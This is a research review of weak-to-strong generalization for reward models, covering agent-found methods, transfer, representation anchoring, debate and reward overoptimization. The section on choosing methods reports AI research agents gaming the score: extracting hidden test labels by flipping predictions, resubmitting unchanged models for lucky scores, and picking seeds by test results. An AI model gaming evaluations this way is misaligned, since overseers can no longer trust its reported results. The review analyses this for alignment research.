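The method that scored 0.93 starts by searching the strong model's internal activations, before any finetuning, for which reply is better. The agent's program shows the model each pair of replies in both orders and records the activations. Because the better reply is the same in either order, the program can train a probe without labels to give confident answers that stay consistent when the order changes, a technique known as CCS. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer where the probe fits best.

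A probe trained in this way may separate better replies from worse ones, but it doesn't identify which group is better. The program therefore chooses the reading of the probe that matches the weak supervisor's labels on most pairs.

The program now has two answers for every training pair, one from the probe and one from the supervisor. If they agree, the program weights the pair by the higher of the two confidences. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the program gives the pair very little weight. It then draws a new training set in which pairs with high weights appear more often, and finetunes the student on the weak labels for one pass.

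After that, the weak labels play no further part. The program makes a small random change to the student's adjustable weights, tries both the change and its opposite on 200 unlabeled training pairs, and moves the weights toward whichever does better. It repeats this many times. Let p be the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and p′ its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score for a pair is

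score = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the student prefers A in both orders, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If p and p′ are both 0.9, the student prefers whichever reply comes first, and the score drops to 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

The whole procedure runs 16 times from different random starting points. Each of the 16 resulting students judges every test pair in both orders. The final answer is the average of their judgments, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

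This is evidence for the salience explanation, at least for this strong model. Consistency and confidence could lead the student to the better reply only if Qwen3-4B-Base already represented something close to reply quality. But a student that always picked the longer reply would be just as consistent, since it would give the same answer in both orders, and only the weak labels push it away from rules like that.

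The second method, EM posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the weak labels as noisy measurements and estimates how much to trust each one. It is named after expectation-maximization, a standard way of estimating something hidden by alternating between two steps.

First, the program prompts the strong base model to pick the better reply in each pair, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It compares only the probabilities the model gives to the answers "A" and "B", and the model doesn't write an explanation. The program then averages these comparisons into an initial estimate for each pair and records how much they vary between prompts.

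Next, the program estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of pair, based on the supervisor's confidence, how strongly the base model favored one reply, how stable that preference was, and whether the two models agreed. It doesn't need correct labels because it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

It then combines the two sources with Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor chose A. Let m be the base model's probability that A is better, t the probability that the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and f the probability that it chooses A when B is better. The new probability that A is better is

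tm / (tm + f(1 − m))

In an invented example, the base model leans toward B, with m = 0.3. If the supervisor is reliable on such pairs, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the result is about 0.66 and the label stays A. If the supervisor is barely better than chance, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the result drops to about 0.34 and the label changes to B.

The student trains on these corrected probabilities instead of the weak labels. Its predictions should now be better than the base model's, so the program uses them to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and correct the labels again. After two such rounds, the student answers test questions by itself.

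Like the 2023 confidence loss, both methods give weight to what the strong model already represents, but they do so more selectively. The confidence loss applies the same α to every example in a batch, whereas EM posterior can follow the supervisor on one pair and the strong model on the next.

Some of the agents' other methods were much simpler. One trained the student for two epochs on the half of the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68. The human researchers had also tried training on confident labels, but none of their methods scored above 0.23. Returning to the full dataset may explain the difference, since it keeps examples that a filter would remove. But the way the agents picked their methods could also have raised the score.

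### Choosing methods by their score on correct labels

The researchers measured the 0.97 on the held-out chat test set, which contains pairs from HelpSteer, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The agents' students weren't supposed to train on these pairs, but the agents received a PGR on them after every submission and used it to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made the test set a validation set, which is data that developers use to choose between versions of a model.

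The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make this point in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* about their own follow-up study, in which the top score was the best of roughly 150. Suppose 150 methods all had a true PGR of 0.5, and measurement added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best would typically score about 0.63. Errors of that size could easily explain the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, since even thousands of attempts would add only about 0.2.

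Agents also used the scores more directly. Some trained many copies of a student with different random seeds, kept the copy with the best PGR, and used it to train the next generation, so the correct labels influenced the training data as well as the choice of method. Others worked out the correct labels for the five test pairs their students were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose or fell. Five pairs would make little difference in a large test, but removing the labels from the sandboxes hadn't fully hidden them.

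Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified entries that cheated. That makes the 0.97 more credible, although the researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. A cap on submissions worked only when it was as tight as about ten over hundreds of hours. In the follow-up study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

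Even without any cheating, a real overseer could not have run this search, because nobody would have the correct labels needed to compute PGR. The finished methods can run without those labels, but the agents used the labels to choose the methods, their settings, and sometimes their random seeds.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this is the usual situation in alignment research. Researchers need to know whether a deployed model would take a misaligned action, but they can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They must rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. An agent that optimizes a proxy may raise its score without improving what the proxy is meant to measure.

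Agents have also done much worse when they had no score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents handled all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those questions were much broader than "raise PGR on this dataset", so the missing score is only one possible reason they failed.

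A search on tasks with known answers could still help an overseer if the winning methods also worked on tasks without known answers. Anthropic hopes agents will find weak-to-strong methods that hold up across many domains, which developers could then use to train agents to judge work that has no answer key.

### Transfer to mathematics and coding

Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat search and applied them to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove parts of a method. The best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

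These results are more convincing than the chat score because the agents hadn't developed the methods on these tasks. Some bias may remain, since the researchers presumably used correct labels to adjust the settings.

The researchers explain that the second method depends heavily on the strong model's answers before finetuning, which were much worse on coding than on mathematics. This description fits EM posterior. Suppose the supervisor correctly chooses A and is reliable, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 as before, but the base model is confidently wrong, with m = 0.05. The formula then gives A a corrected probability of about 0.19, so the method replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

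An overseer without correct labels for coding would have seen two methods work on both chat and mathematics, but could not have scored them on coding to find out that one would do harm there. Checking the strong model's unaided answers might have given a warning, but that also requires some correct answers.

Wen and colleagues ran the search on chat rather than mathematics or coding because chat was harder to exploit. On mathematics and coding, the agents had found ways to score well without using the weak labels or the strong model's abilities. For instance, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so a program could count answers instead of checking them.

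The shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the out-of-distribution tests, so a high score on the RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 pairs doesn't rule out a similar unnoticed shortcut in the chat data. The best method's 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence against one, because a shortcut based on chat replies would be unlikely to help with checking solutions.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the April study, separated the roles of their tests more carefully. Their agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs, by trying to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark, which the agents never saw. The final test, which played no part in that choice, was Petri, an automated audit of a model's behavior in conversation.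 Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained model on almost every audit.

The follow-up involved no weak supervisor, so it doesn't confirm the 0.97. It does show that methods from this kind of search can pass a separate test. But the results did not generalize when the agents worked on only one benchmark, and the chat search also had a single target, even though its data came from four sources. Wen and colleagues recommend that future searches use several datasets and domains from the start.

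### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model far larger than the Qwen student, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method was tested on a production model. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, and press coverage such as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But the research report identifies it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78 on chat. The report is probably right, because it is more specific and comes from the people who ran the trial. If so, nobody has reported a test of the 0.97 method on a production model.

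Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to the method's first step, where the model, when asked to choose between "A" and "B", had too weak a preference to correct many labels. In the formula, m was presumably close to 0.5 for most pairs. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the corrected probability is then about 0.82, which leaves the supervisor's choice in place. If that happens on nearly every pair, the student trains on much the same labels as in naive finetuning.

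They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and don't see the result as a fundamental limit. They tried only the single-letter choice, but could also have let the model reason before answering or compared the probabilities it assigned to each reply's text. Their explanation is plausible, because a production model should be at least as good a judge of replies as a 4-billion-parameter one. But it is untested, and it could excuse almost any failed transfer.

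One trial of one method is weak evidence in either direction. The half-point improvement could also be a small or large share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, depending on the size of that gap. Still, if EM posterior was also the method that failed on coding, it has now failed twice for related reasons. The strong model's initial answers were often wrong on coding and too uncertain to use in the Sonnet 4 trial.

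Searching directly on the production model might work better than transferring a method from small models. Chen and colleagues tried this for their ten kinds of misbehavior. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri scores also guided the search, so the 65% has the same upward bias as the 0.97. The trial also depended on having a usable score for the production model, and preference data would provide one only with reliable labels.

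### What happens to the 2023 ranking

In 2023, reward modeling students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, which put them last in most comparisons. In the 2026 study, the best method did best on chat preferences, where it recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

Like the old order, the new one is not a ranking of the tasks themselves. The agents spent 800 hours raising the score on chat, while mathematics and coding were tested only with methods developed for chat. If the agents had searched on coding for as long, without shortcuts, the coding score might have been much higher. The study also left out chess and the kinds of language task on which the 2023 students did best.

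Most of the known methods did about as poorly on the other two tasks as on preferences, which had already given some reason to doubt that preferences are uniquely hard. In the search, a better method recovered nearly all of the gap on preferences for at least one pair of models. Low recovery in 2023 therefore can't be taken as a fixed property of preference data, though it could still be specific to the ChatGPT comparisons or the 2023 models.

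The ceiling may also have made 0.97 easier to reach. The ceiling model was trained on correct HelpSteer labels, but part of its test came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. If it learned patterns from HelpSteer that don't carry over to those benchmarks, its score on them would understate the strong model's ability. For example, if the supervisor scored 55% on the benchmark pairs and the ceiling model 70%, but the strong model could reach 80% with suitable training, a student that scored 70% would have a PGR of 1 despite recovering only 15 of the 25 available points. Methods that rely on the strong model's own representations, as the agents' best ones did, might lose less accuracy than the ceiling model when the test data differ from the training data. The 0.97 combines results from both kinds of test data, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery came from each.

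## Reward models trained and tested on public preference data

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its ChatGPT comparisons, but they can run the same procedure on public preference data. Le and colleagues did this in 2026 with six datasets and two pairs of models. Naive finetuning recovered most of the gap with one pair and none of it overall with the other. The researchers also tested each reward model on datasets it had not trained on, since developers need reward models that work for more than one set of prompts and labelers.

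### Recovery on six datasets

Three of the datasets are about helpful replies and three about harmless ones, and their labels come from different kinds of judgment. For Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless, people chose between two replies. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 ratings. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred reply is the safer of the two, and RAIL's labels are based on several criteria for responsible AI.

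Le and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to supervise Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-1.7B to supervise Qwen3-8B. Each student trained on about 3,900 to 57,700 pairs, depending on the dataset. They used LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, for three epochs. They kept the final version of each model and averaged the results over three runs.

The table gives accuracy in percent for supervisor, naive student and ceiling model, each tested on the dataset it trained on.

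| Dataset | Llama accuracies | Llama PGR | Qwen accuracies | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 0.99 | 71.1 / 71.5 / 71.3 | 1.73 |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 / 75.7 / 79.3 | 0.32 | 75.7 / 72.7 / 79.2 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.9 / 76.7 / 77.3 | 0.73 | 77.0 / 76.6 / 77.4 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 / 73.1 / 72.5 | 1.23 | 71.8 / 73.3 / 72.7 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 / 90.8 / 89.3 | 1.46 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.1 | 10.25 |
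| RAIL | 89.2 / 90.2 / 91.1 | 0.56 | 89.3 / 88.8 / 92.0 | −0.19 |

Several of these ratios are unstable because the gaps are tiny. Dividing the total gain over all six datasets by the total gap gives a steadier figure of 0.84 for Llama and −0.16 for Qwen. The Qwen figure is still imprecise because its gaps average only 1.3 points. But on HelpSteer3 and RAIL, where the Qwen gaps were widest, the students did worse than their supervisors.

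The Llama result is far above the 10% from 2023, but there are at least two reasons not to compare them directly. Unlike the 2023 models, the Llama student was already a chat assistant, so it had probably learned a good deal about which replies people prefer. The ceiling may also be too low. A ceiling model that trains for three epochs on individual choices can start to fit the noise in them, whereas the supervisor's probabilities smooth out some of that noise. This could explain how some students beat a ceiling model that had the correct labels.

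Low recovery isn't a general property of preference data, but it did appear on HelpSteer3, which had the widest gap for both pairs of models. The human researchers in the agent-search study also recovered little on chat preferences, and their training data included HelpSteer3.

### Testing on a different dataset

A preference shift occurs when a reward model trained on one preference dataset is tested on another. Le and colleagues used training and test datasets from the same category, so a model trained on one helpfulness dataset was tested on the other two. No model in the experiment was trained on any examples from the new dataset.

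They used three scores, all in percentage points of accuracy. Let S be the dataset used for training and T a different one used for testing:

- Raw gain = student's accuracy on S − supervisor's accuracy on S
- Out-of-distribution gain = student's accuracy on T − supervisor's accuracy on T
- Net transfer score = out-of-distribution gain − any loss on S

The loss on S is how far the student scores below its supervisor there, or zero if it scores at least as high. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak one picks labels. With the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the SEAM student scored 62.91% on Anthropic Helpful against its supervisor's 52.96%, an out-of-distribution gain of 9.95 points. On HelpSteer3, it scored 58.36% against the supervisor's 74.03%, a loss of 15.67 points. The loss outweighs the gain, so the net transfer score is −5.72.

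Naive students averaged 1.01 points below the ceiling on their own dataset. On other datasets, they were 6.37 points below a strong model trained on the correct labels for the test dataset. That gap was about 9.7 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 had the largest drop, scoring 75.74% on HelpSteer3 and 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, not much better than guessing. HelpSteer3 examples are much longer, with prompts averaging 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and preferred replies averaging 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

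Weak labels caused only part of that drop. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels reached 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, and one trained on Anthropic Helpful's own correct labels reached 72.64%. The student's total shortfall is thus 18.22 points:

(72.64 − 60.98) + (60.98 − 54.42) = 11.66 + 6.56

The 11.66 points come from training on a different dataset, and the 6.56 from using weak labels instead of correct ones. Averaged over all 24 transfers, the change of dataset accounts for 5.22 points and the weak labels for 1.15.

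Naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers, tied in one, and lost the other by 0.04 points. Overall, they recovered about 0.68 of the gap between the supervisors and the strong models trained on correct labels from the same source. Even the Qwen students, which recovered nothing overall on their own datasets, recovered 0.73 of this gap. Perhaps the Qwen supervisors had learned habits of their own dataset's labelers, which helped only on that dataset.

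Le and colleagues conclude that students can appear successful on their own dataset while failing to transfer. Their accuracies support this, but a reward model trained on correct labels would also do much worse on new kinds of preference data, so most of the failure is not due to weak labels.

Training on a different dataset sometimes worked surprisingly well. Naive Llama students scored 95.66% on PKU-SafeRLHF when trained on RAIL, and 90.83% when trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The researchers can't attribute such differences to one cause, because the datasets differ in prompts, reply styles and labeling rules at once.

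The reported precision may also be unreliable. About 40% of the standard deviations in the appendix are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none is above 0.77, which is odd for results from independent runs. Differences of a point or less between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Anchoring the student's representations

Le and colleagues tried to improve transfer by keeping finetuning from distorting what the strong model already represented. Their method, representation anchoring, penalizes the strong model when its hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) move away from those of a frozen copy of the model from before finetuning.

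Let h be the student's hidden state for a token in the final layer, and h₀ the frozen copy's. Each has d numbers, and a reply has n tokens. The penalty for one reply is

D = (1 / nd) × Σ ‖h − h₀‖²

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply, leaving out the prompt. For replies A and B, the full loss is

loss = weak-label loss + λ(D_A + D_B)

The weight λ was 0.0001. For example, if every number in the hidden states shifted by 10, D would be 100 for each of the two replies and the penalty would be 0.02. The weak-label loss is about 0.69 when the supervisor is undecided and the student scores both replies equally, so a penalty of this size discourages large shifts without preventing learning. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training. In one typical run, anchoring added about 14% to the training time.

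Anchored students scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling on their own datasets. On other datasets, they fell short of it by an average of 5.45 points, compared with 6.37 for naive students. Anchoring helped most on the difficult transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where it raised the Llama student's score from 54.42% to 61.15%.

Le and colleagues count anchoring as best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with naive finetuning, the confidence loss and SEAM. These comprise 10 of 12 raw gains, 13 of 24 out-of-distribution gains and 18 of 24 net transfer scores. The last two groups overlap heavily because an anchored student never fell below its supervisor on its own dataset, which makes its out-of-distribution gain and net transfer score always the same. A few gains in the main results also don't match the accuracies in the appendix, where anchoring leaves the smallest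 shortfall in 11 of 24 transfers. The evidence that anchoring helps on the original dataset is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is the best method for transfer.

Its clearest failure was the same transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, with the Qwen models. The anchored student scored 56.82% and its supervisor 59.43%, for a net transfer score of −2.61. The naive student scored higher on Anthropic Helpful, at 59.39%, but its net score was lower because it had lost 3.06 points on HelpSteer3. A strong Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels reached only 58.40%, so better labels would not have solved this. Stronger anchoring and anchoring the middle layers gave even lower accuracy.

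Other ways of limiting finetuning helped less consistently. For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the raw gain from 1.71 to 2.47 points, while anchoring raised it to 3.57. On UltraFeedback, penalizing changes to the weights rather than the hidden states gained 9.03 points, compared with 7.93 for anchoring, but on Anthropic Helpful it gained 4.16, compared with 8.19. With Qwen, early stopping produced a slightly worse student than naive finetuning.

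Le and colleagues also trained linear probes on the frozen Llama students, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The anchored student's probe scored 75.19% on HelpSteer3, compared with 71.07% for the naive student's, and it also did better on both other helpfulness datasets. A linear probe can therefore read more information about preferences from the anchored student's representations. The results don't include a probe on the original model, so they don't show whether naive finetuning destroyed such information or anchored finetuning made more of it readable.

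The comparison with the ceiling also favors anchoring, because the ceiling models were apparently trained without the penalty. An anchored ceiling model might score higher, which would lower the anchored students' PGR.

The gains still helped when a reward model had to choose the best of four UltraFeedback replies. Anchored Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the top reply 48.86% of the time, compared with 45.17% for naive ones. For models trained on Anthropic Helpful, the difference was only about one percentage point.

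### Preference data beside language tasks

Le and colleagues didn't train the same models on a language task, so their study can't show whether preferences are harder to recover. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) compares the two kinds of task, using Qwen-7B to supervise Qwen-14B on three language datasets and on AnthropicHH, which contains preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by the same researchers, reports results for smaller supervisors with the same student model and language datasets. The table gives PGR.

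| Supervisor and method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naive | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | Not tested |
| Qwen-1.8B, naive | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Not tested |
| Qwen-7B, naive | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-7B, with debate | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The AnthropicHH column is meaningless, even though preferences seem to fit in with the other language tasks, because every model scored close to chance. The supervisor scored 48.8%, the naive student 49.5% and the ceiling model 50.8%, while guessing would score about 50%. The strong model learned almost nothing even from correct labels, so there was no real ability to recover.

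The format is a likelier cause than the dataset itself, since Le and colleagues' models scored around 70% or more on both the helpful and the harmless parts of Anthropic's data. If Lang and colleagues split each pair of replies into separate yes-or-no questions, as they did with multiple-choice answers, the model had to classify each reply as preferred or not without seeing the alternative. A decent reply can be the better one in one pair and the worse one in another, so the reply alone often isn't enough to determine the correct label.

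On BoolQ, naive recovery rose from 0.04 with GPT-2 as supervisor to 0.51 with Qwen-7B, although the student and ceiling stayed the same. Recovery on a language task can therefore be as low as the 2023 reward modeling result when the supervisor is weak enough. Recovery on SciQ hardly changed, so a weak supervisor doesn't affect every language task equally.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) shouldn't count as an independent replication of the ChatGPT result, although it reports recovery figures for "ChatGPT reward modeling" as well as for language tasks and chess. Its methods section describes only language and chess data, and the paper doesn't explain how Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama could have obtained OpenAI's private comparisons. The reward modeling figures also match the 2023 ones for both naive and generative finetuning, and nothing in the paper shows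 that they are new measurements.

Other work uses preference data without measuring whether a reward model recovers the gap. For example, in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a strong model trains on replies that a weak model writes for UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers report how often the strong model's replies win against another model's, but this win rate can't be converted into a PGR for reward modeling.

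### Using debate to improve the weak labels

The debate rows in the table come from a method that trains the student and also improves the supervisor. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers to a question. One makes its case, the other criticizes it, and the first responds. Lang and colleagues add the transcript to the question and train the weak model on both, using correct labels.

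They repeat this with four weak models, each using a debate generated with a different random seed, and average the four predictions to get the weak label for the student. An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), tested a simpler version on SciQ, in which the weak model read the final arguments before labeling each answer.

On SciQ, the student's accuracy rose from 91.5% with naive finetuning to 92.6% with debate, against a ceiling of 93.4%. PGR rose from 0.44 to 0.76, but Lang and colleagues calculated both figures using the supervisor's accuracy without debate, so the increase includes any improvement in the supervisor as well as better generalization by the student. On AnthropicHH, debate raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2%, which is still about what random guessing would achieve.

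Debate may be less suited to preferences than to questions about facts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* that debate beat direct answering when the debaters could see information the judge couldn't, such as a passage of text, but that results were mixed when both had the same information. A supervisor comparing two replies can usually read both in full, so the debaters have no hidden text to quote, though they may notice errors the supervisor would miss.

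The supervisor must also be capable enough to use the arguments. Lang and colleagues ruled out GPT-2 models as supervisors for this reason. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal likewise found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on their baselines in code and logic only when the judge was above a certain ability level.

Above that level, a weaker judge may gain more from debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's judgments stayed more reliable during training when the debate had more turns, while in preliminary tests a third turn brought no advantage with the normal judge. Researchers could test whether this also holds for preferences by giving a small reward model debates about pairs from Anthropic Helpful,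 which Le and colleagues have shown contains a learnable signal.

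## What happens when an assistant is trained against the recovered reward model

The 2023 recovery figures for reward modeling measure only accuracy on a test set of collected replies, because Burns and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning. During training, an assistant writes more and more of the replies that score well, including those that score well by mistake, so the reward model has to score a different mix of replies from the one in the test set.

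### Why the kind of error matters

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a reply plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. This model picks the better of two replies 75% of the time. When it picks the best of 16, its choice is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical reply, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. Random errors reduce the gain, but searching more replies still helps, and with 1,000 replies the gain rises to about 2.3 standard deviations.

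Now suppose another reward model ranks replies perfectly, except that it puts long, rambling ones, which are the worst, at the top. If one reply in 100 rambles, only about 2% of random pairs include one, so the model's accuracy is 98%. Best-of-16 sampling returns a rambling reply for about 15% of prompts, and best-of-500 sampling does so for 99%. The second model is far more accurate than the first, yet heavy optimization against it produces a much worse assistant.

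Students in weak-to-strong experiments may be closer to the second case, because a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that a student can copy.

### Reward overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further optimization against a reward model lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Having people judge every reply would have been too expensive, so they replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against a smaller model and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

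They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized assistant's replies and those of the assistant it started from. Let d be the square root of this divergence. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the assistant is worse than when it started. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt. The largest n that Gao and colleagues tried was 60,000, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2.

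For reinforcement learning, they found a different form:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients have different values here. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d is 7.4. For a similar gain, reinforcement learning moved the assistant much further from its starting point than best-of-n, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

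Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Independent noise of the kind in the first example can't explain the decline, because with only that noise, the true reward would keep rising with the score.

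Gao and colleagues' reward models made such mistakes even though every training label matched the gold model's choice. A weak-to-strong student could make the same mistakes and also copy others from its supervisor. But β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so a large student might hold up better under optimization than its small supervisor. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data hold up equally well, whatever their size. However, all of their reward models were smaller than the model that labeled the data, so neither result shows what β would be for a large student with a weak supervisor.

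Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires the true reward, and an overseer with only weak labels would see the student's score keep rising. A common safeguard is to penalize the assistant for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting point, although they warn that other training settings might change this.

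Another safeguard is to collect new labels during training and update the reward model. If α and β stay constant, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final reward. But if the new labels come from the same weak supervisor, they can only correct errors that the supervisor doesn't share. A reward model that overrates long replies because its supervisor does would learn that bias again in each round.

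Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If comparisons are the limit, going from a thousand to a million raises the gain by a factor of only about 1.4. A developer should also allow more divergence only as fast as log M grows, because going further risks overoptimization. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The predicted dependence on M fitted the results closely.

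Aouad and colleagues then added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The same trend held, with a slightly looser fit. The noise was independent from pair to pair and fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label matters least. A weak supervisor's mistakes needn't have either property, so the result may not carry over to weak supervision. The researchers also only selected or reweighted existing replies, and they name training an assistant as future work.

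### How well accuracy predicts the trained assistant

A reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well and those of reinforcement learning much less reliably. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses. In most of its benchmark, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. Across 113 reward models, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model chose among 16 replies to questions from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

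They then trained assistants with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A low benchmark score roughly predicted a poor assistant, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good assistants. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the assistant or had learned from different prompts, even if it had one of the top scores.

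A weak-to-strong student and its ceiling model start from the same pretrained model and use the same prompts, so a mismatch with the assistant would affect both. The plateau is more relevant because, if the supervisor, student and ceiling model all fall within it, the choice between them may hardly affect the assistant. Even a large difference in PGR would then mean little in practice.

*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale for each judgment, and reports a weaker correlation between their accuracy and the assistant's performance after reinforcement learning. On HelpSteer3, one of the datasets in the 2026 agent search, the correlation was only 0.366, compared with 0.947 for a score that also checks the rationale. A reward model can reach the right judgment for a bad reason, such as a response's length, and the assistant then learns to optimize for that.

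The correlation is low partly because the reward models' accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%. A wider range would probably show a stronger correlation. But weak-to-strong results often differ by this little. On HelpSteer3, the accuracies of Le and colleagues' Llama supervisor and naive student both fall in the range where the R-Align researchers found only a weak correlation.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for this difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the assistant it produces. It also reports that its own benchmark, built around individual users' preferences, tracks best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

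A reward model can also fail as a teacher without making any mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that learning also depends on how far apart the reward model places the replies an assistant is likely to write. They call this spread the reward variance, and prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

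(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Accuracy doesn't measure variance because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a reward model could rank every pair correctly but give fluent replies scores between 0.90 and 0.91 and gibberish a score of −1. An assistant that never writes gibberish would get almost no signal from it. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory.

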